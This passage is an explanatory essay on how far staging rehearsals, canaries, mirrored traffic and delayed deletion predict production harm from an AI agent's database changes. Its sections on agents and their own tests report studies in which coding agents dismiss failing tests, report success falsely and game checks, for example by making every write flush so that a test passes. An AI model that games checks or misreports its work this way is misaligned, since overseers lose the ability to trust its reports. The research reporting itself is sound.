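The third condition is often the easiest to improve. One query listing the largest groups of merged records would take seconds and show the customers without email addresses. Improving the first two conditions may require realistic traffic or a better emulator.

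### Why repetition stops helping

If each rehearsal had an independent 60% chance of exposing the harm, three clean rehearsals would reduce the risk to 0.3%. But some harms can't appear in a given environment, however many times the rehearsal is repeated. If 30% of harmful changes are of this kind, a single rehearsal must expose 86% of the others to catch 60% overall.

| Clean rehearsals in a row | Risk if every harm can appear | Risk if 30% of harms can't appear |
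|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.6% |

In the second case, almost all the benefit of repetition comes from the first repeat, so the company would do better to change the environment than to keep repeating the rehearsal. If a new emulator of the payment provider made half of the hidden harms visible, the lowest risk that repetition could reach would fall from about 1.6% to 0.8%.

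Repeated runs may also not be independent. A frozen script that runs ten times on the same branch, with nobody else using the database, will normally do the same thing each time, so ten clean results are hardly more evidence than one.

### The rule of three

Repetition is more informative when the outcome can vary, as it does when an agent answers refund requests. Suppose the agent handles 300 simulated requests without a mistake. Its true error rate on such requests may still be as high as about 1%, which is the 95% upper confidence limit given by the rule of three (3 divided by the number of trials).

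If the agent makes a mistake with probability p on each request, the chance of n requests in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Any higher error rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the upper limit at 95% confidence. After 300 requests without a mistake, the limit is 1%. If the company receives 2,000 refund requests a month, the clean test is compatible with up to about 20 mistakes a month.

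Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for more than 30 cases and remind surgeons that a complication they haven't yet seen can still happen. For small numbers the exact limit is high, at 63% after three clean runs and 45% after five. Five clean releases therefore can't rule out a lock queue that blocks the site one time in six. Ruling that out would take 17 clean releases.

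*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit as an estimate of the actual rate, in order to be cautious, can lead to bad decisions later. After 30 clean runs the limit is about 10%, and a manager who took that as the agent's actual error rate might reject an agent that makes far fewer mistakes than the staff. The paper recommends starting from what people already know about the risk and updating that with the result, as the formula with h does.

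### Testing in proportion to use

The rule of three applies only if the test requests resemble those customers will send. Three hundred simple refunds show very little about a refund for a cancelled flight paid for partly with a voucher.

Software reliability engineers describe real use with an operational profile, a list of everything people do with a system and how often they do it. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed dividing tests among operations in the same proportions. If a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will still have been tested the most.

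In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa describes a call-forwarding telephone service with 500 test cases to divide among its operations. Forwarding a fax call received 17% of them, or 85. Within each operation, the team then chose values at random, such as whether the fax went to a local number. Musa also says that customers of an AT&T switching system reported a tenth as many problems after the company adopted his methods. This figure compares two releases of one product, so other improvements may have contributed.

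If one in 5,000 actions on the booking site deletes an account, 500 tests shared out in proportion to use will probably include no deletions. Musa's method allows extra tests for critical operations such as deletion. The company must then calculate a separate limit for each operation, because the tests no longer match the mix of operations in real use. Sixty clean deletions give a limit of 5% for deletions, however many log-ins the team has tested.

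An operational profile can also be wrong. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose testers used one to predict its reliability. The system's reliability in beta testing, a trial before general release, differed from the prediction, and the paper attributes this to a different pattern of use.

### What failure-free testing can't establish

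Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if an observer knows only that a program has run for a time T without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). The program has an even chance of running that long again. By this formula, a preview that ran cleanly for 40 minutes has a 2.7% chance of running cleanly for the next 24 hours.

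Hardly anyone would be so pessimistic about an ordinary program, because people usually know more than the test result, such as how similar programs have behaved or how small the change is. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation shows how much of people's confidence comes from such knowledge. In one example, an observer wants to believe that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. The test adds so little that the observer has to believe this almost from the start.

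They also warned that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. An operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and there was no measure of the difference in "stress" between the two. As evidence about production, a clean run in staging has the same limitation.

The problem is worst for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during ten hours of operation. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

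Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Measuring it is certainly easier for a travel website than for an aircraft. But to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of its agent's changes do harm, the booking company would need 3,000 changes with none harmful, by the rule of three. At 400 changes a year, that would take seven and a half years, during which the company will have replaced the agent several times.

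### Why rehearsals are still worth running

A rehearsal can be useful without proving that a change is safe. If a rehearsal costs the booking company $20 and a harmful change costs $10,000, last year's 400 rehearsals cost $8,000 and saved $120,000, even though eight harmful changes got through.

Testing also tends to find the most troublesome faults first, because faults that cause frequent failures soon show up in a test. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an experiment in which programmers fixed one bug after another. After the first fix, the program still failed on 98% of inputs. Two more fixes reduced this to 0.26%, but the next three reduced it only to 0.08%.

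Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The first rehearsal of an agent's migration will usually reveal a misspelt column, a query that deletes far too much, or, if the environment matches production, a missing permission. These mistakes are common, and finding them on a branch takes minutes.

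A rehearsal can still increase risk if it replaces a better check. Suppose a manager who reads every script carefully would catch 40% of the harmful ones, including 40% of those the rehearsal misses. The manager and the rehearsal together would reduce the risk from 5% to 1.2%. If the manager stops reading because the rehearsal was clean, the risk rises to 2.1%. If the rehearsal catches only 30% of harmful scripts, the company would be safer with the manager's review alone than with the rehearsal alone.

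### Agents and their own tests

The agent is usually the first to read a rehearsal's results and decide whether the work is ready. Recent experiments suggest that it often treats its own passing tests as stronger evidence than they are.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, had ten coding agents build 73 software features, each in several stages. The researchers ran hidden tests after every stage and didn't tell the agent the result. The agents finished 73.8% of the stages with a passing test of their own. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

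A passing self-test thus reduced the chance of a defect from 49.6% to 47.3%. By inference, 70% of defective stages and 77% of sound ones ended with a passing self-test, so in the formula s was about 30% and f about 23%. If the booking company's rehearsals were that uninformative, a clean one would reduce the risk of harm only from 5% to 4.6%.

One reason is that agents can repeat their mistakes in their own tests, as they can in seed data. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the first failure involved something the written specification stated explicitly. Self-tests were even less reliable when the agent was building on an earlier mistake. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of stages with a passing self-test were sound.

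The agents also dismissed most failures in their own tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent blamed an older or unrelated problem. It had run the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321, though this quick check would have settled the matter. Some of the dismissals may have been right, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

*FeatureArc* tested long and difficult features, so agents may do better on a short migration. The weakness also appears when agents only judge finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 coding tasks, then had each model estimate the chance that a proposed solution was correct.

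| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Subtracting a fixed amount from the estimates wouldn't make them useful, because the models gave successes and failures similar scores. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, they rated the correct one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could read the solutions but not run the tests, so the experiment shows how they respond to a plausible solution, not how they respond to a clean run.

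Telling the models to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed solutions that they gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions, so it had only become less confident in general. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions than for good ones, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

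Newer models remain poor reviewers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge finished code, half of which was wrong. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. A second agent's approval of the booking company's script would therefore add little to the first agent's approval.

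An independent check helped more. Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents completed 51% of the chains on their own, and 59% when the researchers told them after each failed request only that verification had failed and allowed one attempt at repair. The repairs sometimes broke other things, so the check has to run again afterwards. False alarms did little harm. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the needless repairs left it working. A company can therefore use strict automatic checks on an agent, even if people would find so many false alarms tiresome.

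### Passing a check without doing the work

An agent gets immediate feedback when a command fails, but may get none when the command runs and does the wrong thing. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents working in business-management software, where a wrong field name produced an immediate error but a breach of company policy produced none. One agent invented a rule that damaged circuit boards belong in the fridge and wrote working code that applied it. The agents almost always reported success. The paper suggests that training teaches models to treat a task as complete once the code runs. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

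Showing an agent the checks can also lead it to pass them without doing the task properly. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a software library. When they could use the final tests while they worked, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or didn't write it at all. An agent that knows the rehearsal's pass criteria might do the same with a migration. For example, a script that deletes every customer will pass if the only criterion is that the database accepts the uniqueness rule.

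*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes one such case. Programs often collect output and send it later, and a "flush" command sends it immediately. In Django, a web framework, one flush command had no effect. Instead of fixing it, an agent made every write flush automatically. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The writes had triggered one, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after the first write and then gave only the flush command, no flush happened. The agent's change also caused errors with some outputs that had worked before.

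In another of Gao's cases, an agent's edit broke a function that the test program needed in order to start, so the two requested checks never reached the code they were meant to test. The agent still reported the problem as fixed. Gao records such a check as "unknown", separately from "pass" and "fail". These are single cases and don't show how often agents make either mistake. But a script that only searches a test log for the word "failed" would treat an empty log as a clean rehearsal.

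### How people approve agents' requests

The agent's report then goes to a person, who may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to give an automated result too much weight and overlook evidence against it. Grigorev let his agent apply a Terraform plan without reviewing it himself.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with AI decision aids, which found that explanations can make people rely on an AI more whether or not it is right. People also rely on it more when checking its answer takes a lot of effort, and less when they have to work on the problem before seeing the answer. The booking company's manager can read "all tests passed" in a second, but checking 3,000 pairs of records at a minute each would take 50 hours.

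*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence, because the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

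The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live database. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces most of these approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the decline over a session fits the "approval fatigue" described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production.

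People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections may only reflect a preference for another approach. Even so, the booking company's manager would probably look more carefully at one request to approve the whole migration than at 50 requests to approve its commands.

In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of code reviewers gave AI-written pull requests a lower initial trust rating than human-written ones, and 10.9% gave them a higher one. Experienced reviewers did not differ noticeably from the rest. However, these ratings are self-reported, and a reviewer can distrust an agent in general and still approve its next pull request.

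Anthropic's experiment, the survey and the work on decision aids make it plausible that a clean rehearsal makes people less careful, but they don't show by how much. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show two groups of reviewers the same harmful change, give only one group the clean result, and compare how many in each group approve it, which neither the experiment nor the survey did.

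### What a rehearsal report should state

*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) argues that no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit. "The migration is safe" is not explicit enough. A manager can see what is left out of a claim such as "The script deleted 3,000 records from a full branch made at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the database then accepted the uniqueness rule."

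The report should list what was real, what was imitated, what never ran and what nobody checked. For the booking company's script, it might look like this:

| Heading | Entries |
|---|---|
| Real | The script, identified by its checksum; the production version of PostgreSQL; every row in the database at 9 a.m. on Monday |
| Imitated | The payment provider: a mock answered "deleted" to 3,000 requests and has no payment plans |
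| Never ran | The nightly import from the sales system; month-end billing; log-ins and reports by other users during the migration |
| Not checked | Whether the records in each pair belong to the same person; whether saved passport scans still match a customer |

Each heading relates to a different part of s. Simulated services can hide an effect, a trigger can be missing because some jobs never ran or some users were absent, and the last heading covers effects that appeared but that nobody looked for. The manager can therefore see where another hour of work would reduce the risk most.

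Software should fill in as much of the report as possible, because an agent that overrates its work may also overrate its rehearsal. The release system can record the database version, the age of the branch, the addresses the application contacted and the jobs that ran. If a test didn't start, the system should mark it "unknown". The agent can then list the mocks it wrote. Hora and Robbes suggest that teams put guidance on mocks in the file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads, and the company could use the same file to require this list.

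"Not checked" is the hardest heading to fill in, because nobody can list every possible effect. The company can start by listing the tables, files and outside services that the script touches, then identify which ones no test examined afterwards. It can also ask a second agent to find omissions. The bug-finding results suggest that this would work better than asking whether the report is complete, though the second agent will miss some too.

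The manager should see these entries before the word "passed". The release system could also have the manager estimate how many customers the script should affect before showing the number from the rehearsal. A manager who expects about 300 duplicates and then sees 3,000 deletions will probably want to know why. Experiments have found that people rely less on an AI when they have to think about the problem first, although those experiments didn't involve approving migrations.

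## Using production itself to narrow the gap

During the booking company's rehearsal, nobody logged in while the script ran, and a mock replaced the payment provider. Production has real users, real settings and the current version of every service. Some companies therefore run the last part of a rehearsal in production and limit what it can affect. They do this in three main ways.

| Method | Gap it narrows | What it puts at risk |
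|---|---|---|
| Labelled test requests | Outdated services and different settings | Live data, queues and jobs that the label doesn't reach |
| Mirrored traffic | Invented requests that miss unusual cases | Customers' privacy, and live data if the copy can write to it |
| Canary release | Most remaining differences | The customers who get the new version |

Suppose the agent has also rewritten the sign-up code. The old code creates a new record for every sign-up, while the new code prompts anyone whose address is already on file to log in. All three methods suit this change better than the clean-up script, because the company can run two versions of the sign-up code side by side but has only one customer table.

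### Sending a labelled request through production

Large web applications consist of many services, separate programs that call one another, and in staging some of them are usually out of date. *Moving e2e testing into production with multi-tenancy for increased speed and reliability* (Banda, 2022) describes how this got worse at the food-delivery company DoorDash. Staging lacked good alerts, so many teams ignored it and released straight to production, which left staging without important features. Other developers tried out unstable versions there, which made it even less useful for testing.

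Srivastava, Srivastava and Rathi (2022), in *Simplifying Developer Testing Through SLATE*, describe an alternative at the ride company Uber:

1. A developer deploys the changed service inside production, next to the live version. By default it disappears after two days.
2. The developer sends a test request with a label that identifies this deployment.
3. The gateway, where requests enter Uber's system, looks up the label and adds the changed service's address to the request.
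4. Each service passes this information on with every call it makes. When a call is meant for the service under test, routing software sends it to the changed version.
5. All other calls go to the live versions.

The booking company could send a labelled sign-up through the agent's new code and then through the live customer and booking services. This would reveal a setting that differs in production, or a service whose replies have changed since the last staging update. Because the test is a single request, it would miss faults that appear only under heavy traffic.

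Lyft uses similar labels to let developers share one staging environment without disturbing each other, according to QCon London's *Breaking up Lyft’s Development Monolith*. This is safer than testing in production, but it still uses staging data and traffic.

### How work escapes the label

The label controls where a request goes, but the request can still change production data. Uber stores test riders and drivers in its production databases by default. It therefore allows only test accounts to reach a changed service, and must prevent test riders from being matched with real drivers. Uber (2024) describes separating test records from real ones with either a separate data store or a column that marks each row as test or real.

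If a marker column identifies test accounts, every query has to check it, and the agent's clean-up script might not. Without that check, the script would treat an engineer's real account and test account as duplicates if they had the same email address, and might move the engineer's real bookings to the test account.

A separate database avoids this problem but can bring back the differences that testing in production was supposed to remove. DoorDash's production database requires every user to have a unique phone number, but its test database allows blank ones because developers found it tedious to invent a new number for each test user. Tests could therefore miss a bug in how an application handles that rule.

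Test requests can also escape isolation through queues, where one service leaves a message and another picks it up after the original request has finished. Uber therefore has to store the label with the message. *Setting up Kafka multi-tenancy* (Zhong, Gud and Herrera, 2024) explains that the programs that read the queue need changes too. Programs that read a queue as one group divide the messages among themselves, so a test copy that joined production's group would take some real customers' messages. DoorDash gives test copies their own groups and has them skip messages meant for production.

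DoorDash's advertising team kept test messages away from its production services because the messages could distort the algorithms that choose ads. The company's logistics team decided that its production services could safely process test messages whenever no test copy was available.

Scheduled work has no incoming request from which to inherit a label. A test copy at Uber starts with production's settings, so it can fetch jobs from production's task list unless somebody changes the settings. Uber gives test copies separate lists and excludes them from leader elections, in which copies of a service choose one to do work that only one should do. An agent's code could cause harm in the same way if it ran a clean-up every time it started, even if no test request reached it.

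A label can also fail without harming customers. If Uber's routing software can't find the changed service's address, it sends the request to the live version, so the test may pass without running the new code. Srivastava and colleagues therefore show developers which requests reached the changed service. The booking company's release system should record this too, and mark the result "unknown" if no requests reached it.

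The label also has no effect in other companies' systems. If a labelled sign-up leads to a charge, the payment provider will treat the charge like any other, so the booking company still needs the provider's test mode or a real card that it is willing to charge.

### Copying live requests to a new version

Mirrored traffic tests a new version with customers' own requests instead of invented ones. The live version answers the customer, while the new version receives a copy of the request, and its answer goes to a comparison tool and is then discarded. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* notes that this can also show how the new version handles production volume.

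Using production itself is an especially good way to find undocumented behaviour. In Google's *Client-Transparent Migrations*, the engineer Pavan Adharapurapu explains that some customers come to depend on a system's quirks and even its bugs. Adharapurapu's team moved hundreds of Google's interfaces to new software and treated whatever the old system did as correct.

*Migrating Netflix to GraphQL Safely* (Shin, Shikhare and Emmanuel) describes comparing two versions of the software behind Netflix's mobile apps in this way. The comparison revealed small differences that a person could easily miss, such as a missing identifier and an accented letter stored in a different form.

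Netflix replayed only requests that could safely run twice, and left out personal information. A sign-up can't safely run twice, and it contains personal information. If both versions of the booking company's sign-up code used the live database and the live version ran first, it would create the customer's record. The new version would then find the address on file and ask the customer to log in, so the comparison tool would report a difference even though both versions had worked correctly. If the new version ran first and created the record, the real sign-up could fail.

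Google's tool records what the old version reads from the database and what it writes. When the new version handles the same request, the tool supplies the recorded reads, blocks any writes, and compares the attempted writes with the old version's. This would expose, for example, a version that refuses a request with the correct error message but changes the data before checking the password.

This works best when the new version is supposed to behave exactly like the old one. The agent's sign-up code looks for an existing customer, which the old code never did, so the recording contains no answer to that query. The company could let the new code read from the live database, but the old version would already have changed the data. Calls to outside services have the same problem, and if the copy makes them for real, it could charge a card twice or send two emails.

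Mirroring can also miss customers who rarely send requests. If the company copies 1% of requests for a week, a business customer whose system makes one request a month has about a 0.2% chance of appearing in the sample. Adharapurapu adds that replay predicts response times poorly, because a sample doesn't reproduce production's load.

Running a new version on production traffic alongside the old one is safest when the processing doesn't change production data. One DoorDash team met this condition when it sent all its production events to both its old design and a new one.

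### What a canary can detect

Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment of a new version to production, followed by an evaluation. The rest of the service keeps the old version and serves as the control. If the new version fails on 20% of its requests and receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail.

Rare faults take much longer to appear. At 700 requests a second, a 1% canary receives about 100,000 requests every four hours, so a fault that affects one request in 100,000 will occur there once every four hours on average. The chance that it has occurred at least once is 63% after four hours and 95% after about 12 hours. After a full release, the same fault would occur about 600 times a day.

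Even when the fault occurs, the company may not notice it. Suppose one request in 1,000 already fails for ordinary reasons, such as a lost connection. The canary's 100,000 requests will then include about 100 ordinary failures, give or take ten, and one more won't stand out. The canary would need 40 million requests, or about 66 days, for the extra failures to reach twice the normal variation. The company is much more likely to notice the fault if it groups errors by type, because a kind of error that occurs only in the canary is suspicious even if it happens once.

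A larger canary finds faults sooner. If the company acts after seeing five failures, five customers have already been affected, whether the canary receives 1% or 10% of traffic. A smaller canary limits the damage between the fifth failure and the rollback, and the damage from faults the company is slow to recognise.

Adharapurapu recommends starting a migration at 0.001% of traffic or less and staying there for a week. New problems are rare once the change reaches more than 5% of traffic, and from 5% Google adds 15 percentage points every three days, which takes about three more weeks. Few teams could do this for every change an agent makes. Google advises running only one canary at a time, so a team that releases 20 times a day has at most 72 minutes for each. In that time, a 1% canary at the booking company would have a 26% chance of hitting the one-in-100,000 fault.

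Companies also differ on how to choose the traffic. Google picks requests at random during its migrations, so that no customer moves to the new system all at once. Netflix's "sticky canaries" keep each customer on the same version throughout the experiment. This can reveal a problem that builds up over a visit, but if the new version is faulty, the same customers get it every time.

### When the canary looks healthy

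At CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, engineers compare each canary with freshly started copies of the old version, because newly started programs often behave differently from ones that have been running for days. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* (Dauginis and Chen) describes two faults that this comparison misses. If somebody accidentally deletes part of a service, the canary has no figures for that part, and the system can't tell whether the deletion was intended. If a change to the data format breaks the old version, the canary can have fewer errors than the old copies because only the canary can read the new data. CloudKitchens now also tracks operations from start to finish across its most important services.

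A canary would also miss a problem with the booking company's uniqueness rule, but for a different reason. The rule applies to the whole customer table, so a lock queue would stop log-ins on both the old and new versions, and comparing them would show no difference while the site was down. Google warns that a bad canary can harm its control through shared parts like this table. For the migration, the company needs an alarm based on the absolute number of failed log-ins, as well as the time limit on the lock.

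### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

A staged release can also finish without running the faulty code. This happened before Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full.

On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control, the software that checks whether requests to its cloud are authorised and within their quotas. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a particular kind of policy was present. No such policy existed during the release, so every region appeared healthy.

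Two weeks later, somebody added a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished turning off the faulty feature within 40. Recovery in one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting programs overloaded the database they all depended on.

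The code had gone through a staged release, but the policy data that triggered the fault had not. A longer canary would have helped only if it had still been running when that data arrived.

Google says in its report that a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging. With a flag, Google could have turned the feature on for a few internal projects first, which would probably have limited the outage. But staging would have revealed the crash only if it also contained a policy with blank fields. Google also promised to spread data changes gradually and check them along the way, which addresses the trigger more directly.

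Google Cloud (2026) reported a similar problem on 27 February 2026. A configuration change to a safety filter for its Gemini models caused trouble only with certain requests, but the resulting overload disrupted the service for almost two hours.

An agent can reduce this risk by listing the conditions under which its new code runs and sending a labelled request for each one during the canary. For the sign-up code, these could include an address already on file, a blank address and a customer whose record the clean-up has merged. The company should also count how often each new branch of the code ran, because the canary doesn't test a branch that never runs.

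### Deletions and sent messages

A canary helps least with irreversible actions, because it limits how many people they affect but can't undo the effects. A rollback ends most of the harm from the sign-up code, but it can't restore records that a script has deleted or recall an email that a customer has read.

The warning may also come too late. Suppose the agent's script deletes the first 30 of its 3,000 duplicates and then pauses. A wrong deletion looks like a correct one in the error log, and a customer may not notice a cancelled payment plan until the next instalment is due. If 11 of the 3,000 records belong to somebody else, the first 30 have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The pause is useful mainly if somebody checks all 30 by hand.

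Delayed deletion gives the company more time to discover a mistake. The script could work like this:

1. Mark each duplicate as merged, record which customer it now belongs to, and hide it from the website. Don't tell the payment provider to delete anything.
2. Apply the uniqueness rule only to unmarked records, which PostgreSQL allows through an index that covers part of a table.
3. Wait until the nightly import and month-end billing have run.
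4. Check the provider for payment plans that still use the old customer numbers, and move them.
5. Delete the marked records in small batches.

The delay must be longer than the time it takes to notice the harm. Railway's 48 hours would be long enough to notice a missing database but not a wrong invoice at the end of the month. The records also can't stay hidden forever, because the company is allowed to keep personal data only as long as it needs it.

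Delayed deletion can make a fault reversible, but it can also postpone it. The nightly import may work throughout the waiting period because record 4571 still exists, then fail on the night after the final deletion. The company should therefore treat the final deletion as a separate change and rehearse it on a branch where the marked records are gone.

For messages, the equivalent is an outbox that holds each email for a period such as an hour, so that a person can check the first few and the total number before any are sent. The reviewer will easily notice an unexpected total of 3,000 but may miss a wrong sentence in a correctly addressed email.

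After the final deletion, the company depends on its backups. A list of successful backup jobs shows that files exist, but not whether they contain what the company needs or how long a recovery takes. PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old copy after it lost its database.

The booking company can test this before the change by deleting 30 customers on a branch and restoring them from an actual backup. The agent needs a script that restores only those customers, with their bookings and payments, and leaves newer records alone, because restoring the whole database in production would erase every booking made after the backup. The test should measure how long the restore takes and compare the restored rows with the originals. The script can't restore anything that the payment provider has deleted.

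### Keeping score of rehearsals

Each release also tests how well the staging or preview run predicted the change's effects. To use that evidence, the company has to record the prediction before the release, as OpenAI did with its forecasts of misbehaviour. The release system could store the expected number of changed rows, running time, longest wait for a lock and number of messages sent. It could then measure the same figures in production and check for harm after an hour, after a day and at the next month-end.

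Suppose the company sorts last year's 400 database changes by type:

| Type of change | Rehearsed | Harmful | Exposed in rehearsal | Missed | Risk after a clean rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding tables or columns | 250 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Adding indexes or rules | 100 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Deleting or merging records | 50 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 10.6% |
| All | 400 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 2.1% |

The overall risk is 2.1%, but more than one in ten deletions did harm after a clean rehearsal. Rehearsals exposed three of the eight harmful deletions, and with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 9% to 76%. The company can learn more from the measured quantities, because every release allows a comparison between rehearsal and production, whether or not it does harm. If rehearsals predict lock waits of under a second and production waits are often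 ten times as long, the company can fix the discrepancy before it causes an outage.

False alarms are harder to count, because a change that fails testing before release normally never reaches production. Uber identifies some of them with "placebo" runs, which apply the same test to the unchanged code at the same time. If only the new version fails, the change is probably at fault, but if both fail, the test or the environment is probably broken.

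Uber also repeats failed tests, which reduces false alarms but can hide real faults. A sound change that passes a test 90% of the time will pass at least once in three attempts 99.9% of the time. With 300 such tests, the chance that at least one fails all three attempts is still 26%. But if a change has a real fault that appears in one attempt out of six, it would also pass at least once in three attempts 99.5% of the time. The company should therefore record the failed attempts as well as the final result.

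### Grading the evidence for a claim

Counts take time to build up, and a new kind of change has none. Singh and colleagues offer a measurement framework that doesn't need them. It grades a test environment as strong, moderate, weak or absent on each of 15 dimensions. Some concern realism, such as timing and network behaviour. Others concern the experiment itself, including whether people can observe it, repeat it and contain the damage. The rest include scale, openness to outside review and records of who approved what.

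The grades apply to a particular claim, and the evidence for that claim can be no stronger than the weakest dimension it depends on. The booking company's full branch might provide strong evidence that the script picks out exact duplicates. The test provides no evidence that customers' payment plans will continue, because the mock has no plans, and more rows would not raise that grade. The rule doesn't estimate the probability of harm, and even strong grades on every dimension don't prove that a change is safe.

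One of the 15 dimensions is evidence of transfer, meaning a comparison of what happened in the test environment with what happened in deployment. Singh and colleagues keep this separate from repeatability, since an environment can produce the same wrong result every time. They graded none of the families of test environment "strong" for transfer. Those families mostly concern robots, vehicles, industrial systems and other physical equipment, so the result doesn't directly measure staging environments for web software. But a company can make the same comparison itself by recording how often its staging results match what happens in production.

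None of the engineering accounts from Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Netflix, Google or CloudKitchens gives counts of missed harms and false alarms by type of change. Uber reports that incidents per 1,000 code changes fell by 71% in 2023, but this doesn't show how many harmful changes passed its tests. CloudKitchens comes closest, because it tracks how often its canaries catch real bugs, raise false alarms and miss bugs. People label some of the releases used for this tracking, and a language model classifies others.

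Dauginis and Chen don't publish those rates. They report that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter. The number of canary releases grew by only 28%, so blocked releases per canary release rose by about 42%. They attribute the increase to improvements in the system, which is plausible, but worse code or more false alarms could also have caused it. The unpublished rates would help distinguish these explanations.
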